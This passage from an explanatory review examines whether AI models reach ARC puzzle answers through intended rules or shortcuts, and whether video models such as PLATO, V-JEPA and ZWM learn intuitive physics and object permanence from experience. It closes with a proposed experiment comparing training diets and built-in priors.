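A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's answer grid in more than 90 per cent of the cases they could check, so the rules are reasonable evidence, but not proof, of how the model reached its answer. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 test grids three times, the three rules for a grid all fell into the same category only a little over half the time, so a shortcut on one run doesn't show that the model can't find the intended rule.

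### Digits, images and symbols

When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but the quality of their rules declined less. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the image puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent. For Gemini the figures were about 24 and 6 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. Accuracy therefore overstated how often the models had found the intended concept in text puzzles and understated it in image puzzles.

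The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured grids, not digits. Someone who had to read rows of numbers might notice numerical patterns too. Beger and colleagues agree that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and that others have made it from scores on the same digit versions of the puzzles.

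They also ran a small test of whether a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, depends on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for black and "?" for blue, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, accuracy fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23 to 15 per cent on those of ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model rely too heavily on the usual digits. Rows of punctuation might also be harder for a model to process. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

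### Five uses of one rule

A person who has understood that the top and bottom shapes disappear can do more than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can too. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term for correct answers that give a false impression of understanding. For each puzzle, the model had to do the following:

- write a program that carries out the rule on many new grids;
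- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule;
- invent a pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a right-hand grid to a possible left-hand grid.

The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own, called P-ARC. The table compares success on the usual test, completing one grid, with success on all five others.

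| Model | ARC-AGI-1: one grid (%) | ARC-AGI-1: all five (%) | P-ARC: one grid (%) | P-ARC: all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Much of the drop comes from having to pass five tests instead of one. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.4 scored between 74 and 85 per cent on each of the five tests, so it was nearly as good at most of them as at completing a grid. If the model's results on the five tests had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34 per cent of puzzles.

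To check how much the variety of tests added, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Giving the five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, whereas repeating a single test five times exposed a failure in 20.2 per cent. Variety revealed some extra failures, but most of the failures were ordinary unreliability that repetition would also have revealed.

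The programs for the new puzzles are better evidence of shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64 per cent of the P-ARC test grids but wrote a correct program for only 25 per cent of the puzzles. Across the five models, about 85 per cent of the faulty programs ran but produced a wrong grid, so the models usually got the rule wrong rather than the code. However, the program test is strict, because a program fails if it mishandles one unusual grid. If the examples fit several rules, a model can also fail by choosing a reasonable one that the designers didn't intend.

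Models sometimes wrote a correct program and then made a mistake on another test of the same puzzle. Only 21 per cent of these mistakes on ARC-AGI-1 agreed with the model's program. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often contradict rules they have correctly stated, but the low figure is almost guaranteed because a mistake can hardly agree with a correct program. Each test also began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again without seeing its program. A more informative result is that GPT-5.4 still got about 18 per cent of its invented pairs wrong after writing a correct program.

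Nobody has given all five tests to people. The designers kept a P-ARC puzzle if at least one colleague could complete its test grid, which is little evidence of how often a person would pass all five tests. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, although Claude had a large thinking budget. Without that budget, its score for passing all five tests on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 38 to 22 per cent, so limited thinking time may explain part of the weakness.

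### New puzzles on familiar concepts

*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes another way to catch shortcuts, by generating many more puzzles on the same 16 concepts. Its generator combines a scene, a way of choosing shapes and an action. For example, the scene might be a yellow rectangle with red cells around and inside it, and the rule might be to recolour the cells inside. If the rule applies to the cells above a shape instead, the puzzle tests "above and below". The researchers made 100 puzzles per concept, each with three examples and ten test grids, and checked by hand that the examples made the rule clear.

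They tested only models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored as follows on the old and new puzzles.

| Concept | Original ConceptARC (%) | New puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 97.8 | 83.3 |
| Above and below | 93.3 | 73.4 |
| Order | 73.3 | 40.3 |
| Same and different | 95.6 | 36.3 |
| Count | 91.1 | 33.3 |
| All 16 concepts | 86.7 | 63.5 |

The researchers had expected the new puzzles to be no harder than the originals, and they suspect that some models had seen the originals, which have been public since 2023. The drop on counting may have another cause, because the original puzzles usually show a count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones show it as stripes drawn over the grid. But a solver with a general concept of number should cope with a new display, so this difference doesn't entirely excuse the drop. Without human scores on the new puzzles, it is hard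 to say how much of the drop occurred because they are harder.

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. Its success was usually partial, as with the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues asked.

The researchers also trained VARC, the small vision network, from random weights on the new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18 per cent of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77 per cent right and solved all ten grids in 58 per cent of puzzles, more than any language model managed with three. Models may therefore use some shortcuts only because a few examples don't rule them out. People manage with a few examples, though, and by Chollet's definition, a system that needs fewer examples to learn is more intelligent.

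Finally, the researchers checked whether a model's internal representations of two puzzles are more similar if both puzzles require the same action, such as moving or recolouring a shape. On their measure, where chance is 50 per cent, Qwen3.5-27B reached 73 per cent for shared actions and 64.5 per cent for shared concepts. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity barely reduced the figure for actions. The model seems to have formed some general categories, though not mainly the ones that the benchmark's designers chose. The researchers haven't yet shown that it uses these categories to solve puzzles.

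Newer models no longer score below people on the original ConceptARC. With one attempt, Qwen3.5-27B scores 87 per cent and people score 73. It is less clear whether these models rely on shortcuts as often as o3 did, because neither of the 2026 studies repeated the comparison of stated rules. Both studies also left out the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Is an unintended rule a worse rule?

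Mitchell's group takes unintended rules as a sign that models lack some of the core knowledge the puzzles were meant to test. Their 2025 paper suggests that models have no strong sense of objects. Words such as "shape" and "line" were more common in people's rules than in models' rules, which more often used words such as "cell" and "row". Unintended rules were most common in puzzles about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack, where they made up 71 per cent of the models' workable rules for text puzzles.

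In one of these puzzles, Claude chose the shape that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule often works, because the shapes on top hide part of the one at the bottom. But if a ring lay on top of a solid square, the ring might fill less of its rectangle than the square does, and the rule would then give the wrong answer. A person who saw the ring lying on the square wouldn't make this mistake.

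The opposing view is that an unintended rule that works is still an abstraction. A few examples never determine a single rule, and "intended" only means that the designers had it in mind. Some unintended rules are also quite general, though they can still fail when the puzzle changes in certain ways. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta cell touching black background connected to the edge of the grid. This is a sound way to define "outside", and it works for a container of any shape. But it fails if a solid three-by-three magenta square lies outside the container, because the middle cell touches no background and would not be erased.

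Defenders of this view can add that people use shortcuts too. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from attempts by more than 1,700 people. They started with a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model change a few lines. If the altered program reproduced someone's wrong answer exactly, they kept it as a possible account of the rule that person had followed. After filtering out trivial wrong answers, they found such programs for about half of the rest.

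The altered programs for the 400 training puzzles were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers applied the same procedure to correct answers, the programs became only 5 per cent shorter, so people's mistaken rules seem to have been simpler. About 21 per cent of the wrong answers the researchers could reproduce matched a rule that fits some of the examples but not all. One such rule, which fits two of three examples, picks the rightmost object instead of the least common one. On the training puzzles, 41 per cent of these partial rules, the largest group, fitted the examples that people saw first. Reasoning models also simplified rules and adopted partial ones, and their reasoning effort predicted how much they did so.

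These results show that people take shortcuts, but mostly of a different kind from Gemini's ranking rule. Only 1.7 per cent of the reproduced human errors matched a rule that fits every example yet gives the wrong answer. People more often seem to settle for a simple rule before checking all the examples, whereas the models' unintended rules fit all the examples and are sometimes very elaborate. But LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers, so their figures can't be compared directly with figures for the rules behind correct answers. An altered program also shows only which rule would produce an answer, and the person may have reached it differently.

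The two views make different predictions about transfer. If unintended rules reflect missing core knowledge, models that use these rules should fail whenever the accidental pattern disappears, even if the objects behave as before. They should also fail outside grids, on pictures and physical scenes that depend on the same concepts. Giving a model more examples of one puzzle would then stop it from using a shortcut on that puzzle, but leave it just as likely to find another shortcut in the next.

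If unintended rules are just different abstractions, success should depend on how widely each rule applies, regardless of whether people would think of it. A model should drop the ranking rule as soon as it is given an example that contradicts it, and adopt one that works. It should also do no worse on new tasks than a model with the same score but more humanlike rules. GPT-5.2's lower score with unfamiliar symbols fits the view that knowledge is missing, and VARC's improvement with 24 examples fits the view that the original examples left too many rules possible. But all these experiments used only coloured grids, so they can't show whether a model that takes shortcuts there will also fail to identify which of two real objects is on top.

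## Can core knowledge be learned from raw experience?

Coloured grids leave out most of what infants seem to know about objects, which concerns how solid things move, collide and hide one another. Video shows all of this. If a network with no built-in notion of objects can learn one from video, designers don't have to supply it.

Researchers test video models much as psychologists test infants, by comparing their responses to possible and impossible events. Infants tend to look longer at the impossible ones. Many video models learn by predicting parts of a video they haven't seen, so researchers can show such a model the start of an event, have it predict the rest, and measure how far the prediction is from what happens. They call this error the model's "surprise". The model gets a trial right if its error is larger for the impossible event, so guessing would be right half the time.

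### A ball behind two pillars

An impossible video might be harder to predict for some irrelevant reason, such as more movement. To prevent this, *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) uses test videos in sets of four, two possible and two impossible. In one set, a ball may roll behind two pillars with a gap between them. The researchers made the impossible videos by cutting up the possible ones and rejoining the pieces. Every frame of an impossible video, and every pair of neighbouring frames, therefore also occurs in a possible one, so a model can't succeed by spotting an odd picture or a sudden jump.

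Suppose a model makes one error whenever the ball appears where the model didn't predict it, or fails to appear where the model did. (Real prediction errors vary continuously, and these counts are invented.)

| Start of video | Gap between pillars | Beyond second pillar | Errors if the model remembers hidden balls | Errors if it forgets them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible: ball rolls behind first pillar | Ball appears | Ball appears | 0 | 2 |
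| Possible: no ball | Empty | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible: ball rolls behind first pillar | Empty | Ball appears | 2 | 1 |
| Impossible: no ball | Ball appears | Empty | 2 | 1 |

In the third video, a model that tracks the ball while it is hidden predicts that it will appear in the gap. The gap stays empty, so this prediction is wrong. The model still places the ball behind the first pillar, so it makes a second error when the ball comes out from behind the other one. Its errors add up to four for the impossible videos and none for the possible ones. A model that doesn't track hidden objects makes two errors on each pair, so it does no better than chance.

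### PLATO starts with objects

Piloto and his colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, built a model called PLATO. One part compresses each object in a video frame into a short list of numbers. Another stores a memory of each object, computes how the objects affect one another, and predicts each object's list for the next frame. They trained PLATO on computer-generated clips of objects rolling, falling, colliding and dropping into containers, but never on the events in the test.

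The researchers compared PLATO with a "flat" network that described the whole scene in a single list, as long as all of PLATO's object lists together. The flat network also had about four million more adjustable weights for making predictions. The table gives the percentage of trials each got right, averaged over five training runs.

| Concept | PLATO (%) | Flat network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects move on unbroken paths | 89 | 71 |
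| Moving objects don't change direction without cause | 73 | 69 |
| Solid objects don't pass through one another | 72 | 50 |
| Objects don't cease to exist | 68 | 51 |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66 | 49 |

PLATO learned this from little video, averaging 75 per cent after 50,000 clips, or 28 hours. It also scored 79 and 97 per cent on two versions of the rotating-screen test that Baillargeon and her colleagues had given to infants, although its training clips included no such screen.

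PLATO started without any physics, since it showed no effect before training. But the researchers' software outlined every object in every frame and kept track of which was which, so PLATO did not have to learn where one object ends and another begins, or whether the ball in this frame is the ball from the last one. According to Spelke, infants get much of this from core knowledge. PLATO's results show that a network can learn some physics if the objects are already picked out and tracked for it.

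Describing a scene as separate objects may also matter less when the test resembles the training. In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues trained both networks on events closer to those in the test, and PLATO's advantage was considerably smaller. They suggest that such descriptions mainly help a network apply what it has learned to unfamiliar events.

### V-JEPA starts without them

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, is not given outlines of objects and has no separate memory for each one. Its encoder turns small patches of video into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the patches contain. During training, the software hides a large block of the picture for the whole clip, and the model's predictor tries to predict the features of the hidden part from the rest. Because the model predicts features rather than pixels, it can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact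 flicker of leaves in the wind.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on three collections of possible and impossible events. (Co-author Yann LeCun has long argued that machines should learn in this way.) V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video, but they took a different test. Because they produce only text, the researchers showed them a possible and an impossible video and asked which was impossible.

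The contrast between predicting features and predicting pixels is less clear than these results suggest. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) classes Nvidia's Cosmos model as a pixel predictor because it predicts compressed codes designed for reconstructing the picture, yet Cosmos scored 85 per cent on IntPhys.

V-JEPA didn't need a great variety of video. A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials, on subjects such as cooking, scored over 70 per cent on every concept the researchers considered. But it went through those hours about 2,000 times, which is equivalent to 30 years of video. The kind of video also mattered, since a version trained on some 200,000 short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

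Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge, but their results support this only for some concepts. V-JEPA did much better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects continue to exist, move on unbroken paths and keep their shape. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through one another. The researchers suggest that objects may not interact often enough in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

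### From 98 per cent to 54

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues then made a harder test, IntPhys 2. Its 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos have shadows, detailed backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera, and objects stay out of sight for longer. The same type of V-JEPA model that had scored 98 per cent on IntPhys scored 54 per cent on the main part of the new test, and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5. The highest-scoring language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 56, and people scored 96. The models' scores are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they may overstate how well the models usually do. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

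Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the problem, since V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. If so, a model could understand that hidden objects continue to exist and still fail because an object was hidden for too long.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictions include an object that has been hidden. They showed the model a moving ball, then hid only the strip of the picture that the ball was moving along. The model had to predict the features of that strip, and they checked whether its prediction was closer to the features of a strip with the ball or to those of an empty one.

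In the first quarter of a second, the middle-sized version's prediction was closer to the strip with the ball in 92 per cent of scenes. In the next quarter of a second, it was closer in none. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the model predicted it in 41 per cent of scenes on average, whereas copying the last visible picture would have given 97 or 98 per cent. The model did better when the researchers also hid 90 per cent of the remaining picture, as in its original training. The middle-sized version then kept predicting the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the smaller and larger versions still stopped predicting it almost at once.

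The encoder still held information about the ball after a box closed over it. For the next three and a half seconds, a simple classifier could determine from the encoder's features whether the ball was inside, with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. The predictor had access to those features but hardly used them.

This version of V-JEPA 2 scores 84 per cent on IntPhys, so a model can do well on that test and still lose a moving ball within half a second. Xie and Alanwar found more direct evidence that the score is a poor measure of object permanence. When they gave the predictor extra training on synthetic scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens, its IntPhys score rose to 93 per cent. When they instead used similar scenes in which nothing moved, it rose to 94 per cent. Even scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame, the opposite of what a model would need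 to see to learn permanence, raised the score to 89 per cent.

A model can also get a trial right because of something elsewhere in the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, and measured a model's error there as well as over the whole video. They tested one V-JEPA model, partway through training, on 150 pairs of videos from PLATO's test. The model got 66 pairs right when judged on the whole video, but in 19 of these its error at the marked place was higher for the possible video than for the impossible one. In another 24 pairs, the error at the marked place was higher for the impossible video, but errors in the rest of the picture outweighed it.

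### Video from children's heads

Online tutorials are edited films made by adults, and they are very different from what an infant sees. To get closer to an infant's experience, researchers have trained models on recordings from small cameras worn by young children.

The first results were poor. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from three children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, exactly chance. Su and colleagues suggest that the model may also need information about the child's own movements. But V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52 per cent in the same comparison. If every model scores near chance, the test can't show which kind of experience is better.

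Xu and Cai used easier tests and a larger collection of recordings, totalling 868 hours. Their model stayed near 50 per cent on PLATO's test and reached the mid-50s on IntPhys.

These models also had much less training than the successful ones. Xu and Cai's model processed 2.7 million clips, counting repeats, and Su and colleagues' model processed fewer than half a million. A V-JEPA model trained on internet video, which did better in Xu and Cai's comparison, processed about 277 million clips and was also several times larger than theirs. Nobody has trained V-JEPA on children's recordings for as long as on tutorials, so the poor scores may have little to do with what the children saw.

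Aw, Kotar and colleagues got much more out of such recordings with a different method in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) learns from pairs of frames less than half a second apart. It receives the whole first frame but only 10 per cent of the second, in scattered patches, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly help the model work out what has moved.

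Once the network is trained, the researchers get answers from it by altering its input slightly and seeing how its prediction changes. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one small patch of the cup in the input. The network predicts the resulting picture, and the researchers count whatever moves with the patch as part of the cup. The four-month-olds who watched a half-hidden rod relied on the same cue. The method is "zero-shot" because the network needs no labelled examples of objects.

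ZWM was trained on 868 hours of recordings from 34 children, or about three months of waking life. It then followed points from one frame to the next about as well as networks trained on labelled data, though it was slightly worse on computer-generated scenes. It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It separated objects about as well as some networks trained on human labels, but not as well as the best one. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings only once, roughly in order of the child's age.

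The researchers also tested physical understanding, using short clips in which a hand moves one or two objects, for instance by pulling away an object's support. ZWM was right nearly every time in almost all categories. V-JEPA 2 was too with its usual training, but not when it had trained on the children's recordings. ZWM's method therefore seems to suit such recordings better than V-JEPA 2's does.

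The physics test is fairly lenient. It counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is, and the network is shown where the hand ends up. It also only tests objects in plain view. ZWM works from two frames, so it can't keep track of an object that went out of sight earlier. Aw and colleagues name object permanence as a task for later versions.

### Lessons in permanence

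Specially designed video might teach a model that hidden objects persist, even if ordinary video doesn't. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* proposes supplying core knowledge through synthetic data, and Luo and Deng, who co-wrote the paper, have since helped to try this.

For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that generate animated scenes, some modelled directly on infant experiments. The programs produced 1.5 million five-second clips, or about 2,000 hours. The first half of each clip sets up an event, and the model has to generate the second half. In one scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. After half a turn, the ball should be under the cup now at the back.

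The researchers retrained Cosmos3-Nano, a video model from Nvidia, on these clips without changing its architecture. Twenty people then compared its videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made which. It came third overall and first among the four models that continue a video from where it stops. In the turntable scene it lifted the right cup, whereas Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, lifted the one at the front. The retrained model ranked first when a moving screen covered stationary objects, but only eighth on collisions, where V-JEPA is also weak.

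These results don't show how much the training helped, because the comparison left out Cosmos3-Nano as it was before that training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture may explain part of the lead over the other models. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the model may have learned how turntables and tunnels behave in these animations without learning the general principle that hidden things persist.

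Xie and Alanwar's extra training raises the same doubt. After only 3,000 training steps on scenes with boxes, V-JEPA 2 predicted the hidden ball every time, and it did nearly as well against backgrounds from real video. But it had learned to predict a hidden ball by default, and often did so even in clips whose last frames showed that the ball had gone.

Designed scenes may not be necessary, though. Xie and Alanwar also continued V-JEPA 2's training on ordinary video, with a block of the picture hidden throughout each clip as before. The smallest version, which had lost track of a moving ball almost at once, now kept track of it for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. It still mostly lost track of a ball that had stopped. When they also hid some blocks only from partway through the clip and added a few synthetic boxes, the model kept track of the stationary ball to the end but tended to leave a moving one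 frozen where it was last visible.

### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a human infant. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day, need no parental care and can live in a controlled environment from the moment they hatch. Justin Wood and his colleagues hatch chicks in darkness and raise each one alone in a chamber where it sees a single virtual object. Automated equipment records the chick's behaviour day and night for two weeks.

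The chicks learn to recognise their object from new viewpoints, even though turning such an object can change the image more than replacing it with a different one. Chicks raised with one object can also pick it out from a background, and they show object permanence.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) tested chicks and artificial agents raised in the same visual environments. It found that 87 per cent of the chicks learned to recognise their object across large changes in its appearance, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. The agents also differed widely from one another, although they all had the same network design.

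Since both groups had the same surroundings, the chicks must have brought something that the machines lacked. It could be some knowledge of objects, or just a better way of learning from what they saw. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) supports the second possibility, reporting that some vision transformers, like chicks, learn to see by using the order in which views appear. Two views a moment apart usually show the same object, so a network can learn that very different images may belong to one object.

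Chicks may need at least as many hours of experience as machines. Two weeks is 336 hours, so even allowing for sleep, a chick may spend as long looking as the 128 hours of tutorials that were enough for V-JEPA. But V-JEPA was trained repeatedly on footage of thousands of different things, whereas the chick saw only one object and went through its experience once. The comparison also covers only recognition. Nobody has trained a machine on a chick's experience and then tested it for object permanence, which would be more relevant to core knowledge.

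### What the designers still supplied

V-JEPA shows that a network can do well on IntPhys without any explicit concept of an object. PLATO's flat network had made such a concept look necessary, but V-JEPA learned differently and from far more varied video. So the claim that designers must build in objects is wrong for the events in IntPhys. This conclusion is limited because an IntPhys score is weak evidence about object permanence.

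The designers still influenced what the model learned by choosing to have it predict features and by choosing which parts of the video to hide. Xie and Alanwar's experiments suggest that the choice of what to hide can influence whether a model treats a hidden object as continuing to move or as staying still. These choices are priors, but not knowledge of objects. The same method can train a network to predict hidden parts of a sentence or a sound recording, so this is the kind of general-purpose bias that Buckner says an empiricist can accept.

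ZWM is a more borderline case. Its network learns from the recordings which parts of a scene move together, but its designers wrote the procedure that treats whatever moves together as one object. This procedure is close to Spelke's principle that objects move as connected wholes. Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learning method and such procedures are innate and everything else comes from experience. They regard their results as evidence against stronger nativist views, which hold that infants also start with many concepts.

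All this evidence is about objects, which are only one part of core knowledge. Aw and colleagues found that parts of ZWM's network follow the hand when predicting what an object will do, but a network can follow a hand without representing what the person wants. In some of the animated scenes, three balls go into a tunnel and three should come out. Infants can predict this by tracking each ball, so it doesn't test their sense of approximate number. None of these experiments tested whether a model that learns from video can tell 4 things from 12, as newborns can, or expects someone to take the shortest way to a goal.

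## What evidence would tell the views apart?

The video experiments bear mainly on the built-in claim. The other claims need their own evidence, and researchers would argue less if they agreed in advance what would count against each one.

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mastery: human-level AI must master core knowledge | A machine copes with unfamiliar everyday situations as dependably as people do, but does badly on tests of objects, agents, number or space |
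| Built-in: designers must supply core knowledge | A machine that starts without such knowledge learns to abstract as well as one that starts with it |
| Puzzles-alone: idealised tasks are enough to learn abstraction | Networks trained on ever more varied puzzles stop improving on new concepts, while the same networks with richer training continue to improve |
| Rich-experience: a system needs varied natural input | A machine trained only on puzzles learns new concepts, in puzzles and in natural scenes, as well as machines with richer training |

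The claim that puzzles alone are enough is the hardest to refute, because it is about what is possible. Even if a hundred networks trained on puzzles fail, a better network or a better set of puzzles might still succeed. Each of the other claims is that something is necessary for abstraction, so a single machine that could abstract without it would refute that claim.

### Why scores can't settle it

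A high score from a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra fits nearly every view, because the model was trained on rich data, has whatever core knowledge it learned from that data, and has practised on problems with checkable answers.

Low scores don't show what abstraction requires any more than high scores do. In June 2026, Ye and colleagues noted that leading systems scored 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and took this as a sign that even the most advanced systems struggle to combine rules. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from richer data, more practice or better memory.

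Ye and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own solver. They ask whether its small gain from written descriptions came from transferring abstractions or only from the network becoming better suited to puzzles of that kind. They argue for transfer but accept that a definite answer would need controlled experiments.

### Two experiments that come close

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* mainly compared a video model and a language model of similar size, each with the same kind of small trainable add-on. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75 per cent of the ARC-AGI test and the language model 8 per cent. But the models differed in design and in the amount and type of earlier training. The video model normally takes a written prompt, so it had probably learned from captions as well.

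Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, controlled much more. They trained 16 copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, each on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a single source, such as law, food or computer code. They then attached the same image-processing network to every copy and gave each the same training on pictures.

The copies differed considerably in how well they answered questions about pictures, although none had seen a picture during its first training. On questions about spatial relations, counting and visual puzzles, the best copies had learned either from code, mathematics and academic writing or from highly descriptive subjects such as art and food. "Language" is therefore too broad for a fair test. If a language-trained network did well on ARC, the researcher would still need to find out whether it was stories or programs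 that had helped.

### One network, four diets, two starting points

A more decisive experiment would apply this method to very different kinds of training. A researcher would take one network design that can process text, pictures and the results of actions, and train separate copies on four diets:

- puzzles, including grids, letter strings and Raven-style problems;
- ordinary writing;
- natural video of homes, streets and workplaces;
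- interactive experience, in which an agent moves around a realistic simulated house and handles things.

Half of the copies on each diet would start without any built-in knowledge of objects or geometry. The other half would have a separate memory for each object, like PLATO, and would treat a rotated shape as the same shape, like CompressARC. This would give eight groups, all with the same amount of computation and data. Each group would need several copies with different random starting weights, so that the researcher could tell real differences between groups from luck.

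Every copy would then get the same brief training in how to answer, because a network trained only on video can't fill in a grid. The tests would cover new puzzles, natural scenes and new concepts. A new concept might be a "linker", the one item whose removal would split the rest into two groups. In a grid it could be the middle square of a chain, and in a photograph a stepping stone halfway across a stream. After a few examples in grids, the network would have to find linkers in photographs, or the reverse.

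Mitchell also recommends testing whether a system still recognises a concept when the number of elements increases, irrelevant details are added or the same idea takes a different form. These variations would help expose shortcuts.

Suppose the groups without built-in priors got the following percentages right. All the numbers are invented.

| Diet | New puzzles | Natural scenes | New concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
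| Puzzles | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Language | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Natural video | 45 | 65 | 42 |
| Interactive experience | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The puzzle-trained networks would do best on new puzzles, but the other tests would show that they had learned little that applied elsewhere. Testing only on puzzles would therefore overstate the value of training on them. The interactive group's 18-point lead over the video group on new concepts would suggest that acting adds something to watching. But a simulated house also looks different from natural video, which could explain the lead, so another group should only watch recordings of what the agents saw. Hill and colleagues similarly isolated one factor by changing only the point of view in their grid world.

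The built-in priors make further patterns possible. The next table gives invented scores on new concepts for just the puzzle and interactive diets.

| Pattern | Puzzles, no priors | Puzzles, priors | Interactive, no priors | Interactive, priors | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | 60 | 61 | Rich experience is necessary, but built-in priors are not |
| B | 58 | 60 | 60 | 61 | Puzzles alone are enough |
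| C | 15 | 60 | 18 | 62 | Built-in priors are necessary, but rich experience is not |
| D | 15 | 20 | 20 | 62 | Both are necessary |

In pattern A, changing the diet adds 45 points without the priors and 41 with them, whereas the priors add at most 5 points to either diet. In pattern D, richer experience without the priors adds only 5 points, as do the priors with the puzzle diet, but the two together add 47. Either one would look almost useless if tested alone, so the researcher must test every combination.

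The pattern might also change with the size of the network. Han and colleagues trained models of five sizes and found that, on questions about space and counting, the largest gained most from additional text, while smaller ones soon levelled off. So a small interactive agent could fail where a larger one would succeed. Comparing a vision model trained on photographs with one that starts from random weights takes far fewer resources, but it tests only a small part of this design.

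### What the experiment has to control

"The same volume of data" is ambiguous even when two networks learn from the same type of puzzle. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* measures the amount of practice as

*B* = *D* × *V* × *P*

where *D* is the number of original examples, *V* is the number of versions of each, and *P* is the average number of times the network trains on each version. In its standard preparation on the public training puzzles, TRM gets 1,302 × 1,001 × 100, or about 130 million presentations. VARC gets 400,000 × 1 × 100, or 40 million. TRM thus has over three times as much practice, but VARC has about 300 times as many original examples. No common unit exists at all for text and video. The best solution is probably to match computation exactly and repeat the experiment with several volumes of data.

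Rotated and recoloured copies of puzzles should count as priors, so the puzzle group without priors can't have them. Researchers would then need far more puzzles than people could make by hand, and hand-written puzzle generators bring in priors too. A program could combine rules at random instead, but many of the resulting puzzles might be pointless or unsolvable.

The researcher must also remove puzzle-like material from the other diets. Internet text includes discussions of ARC and code for rotating grids, and online video includes people playing puzzle games. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that grammar researchers use for this. They remove every sentence with a particular construction, train one model on the remaining text and another on the full text, and compare the two. If the first model does nearly as well, it must have learned the construction from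 other evidence.

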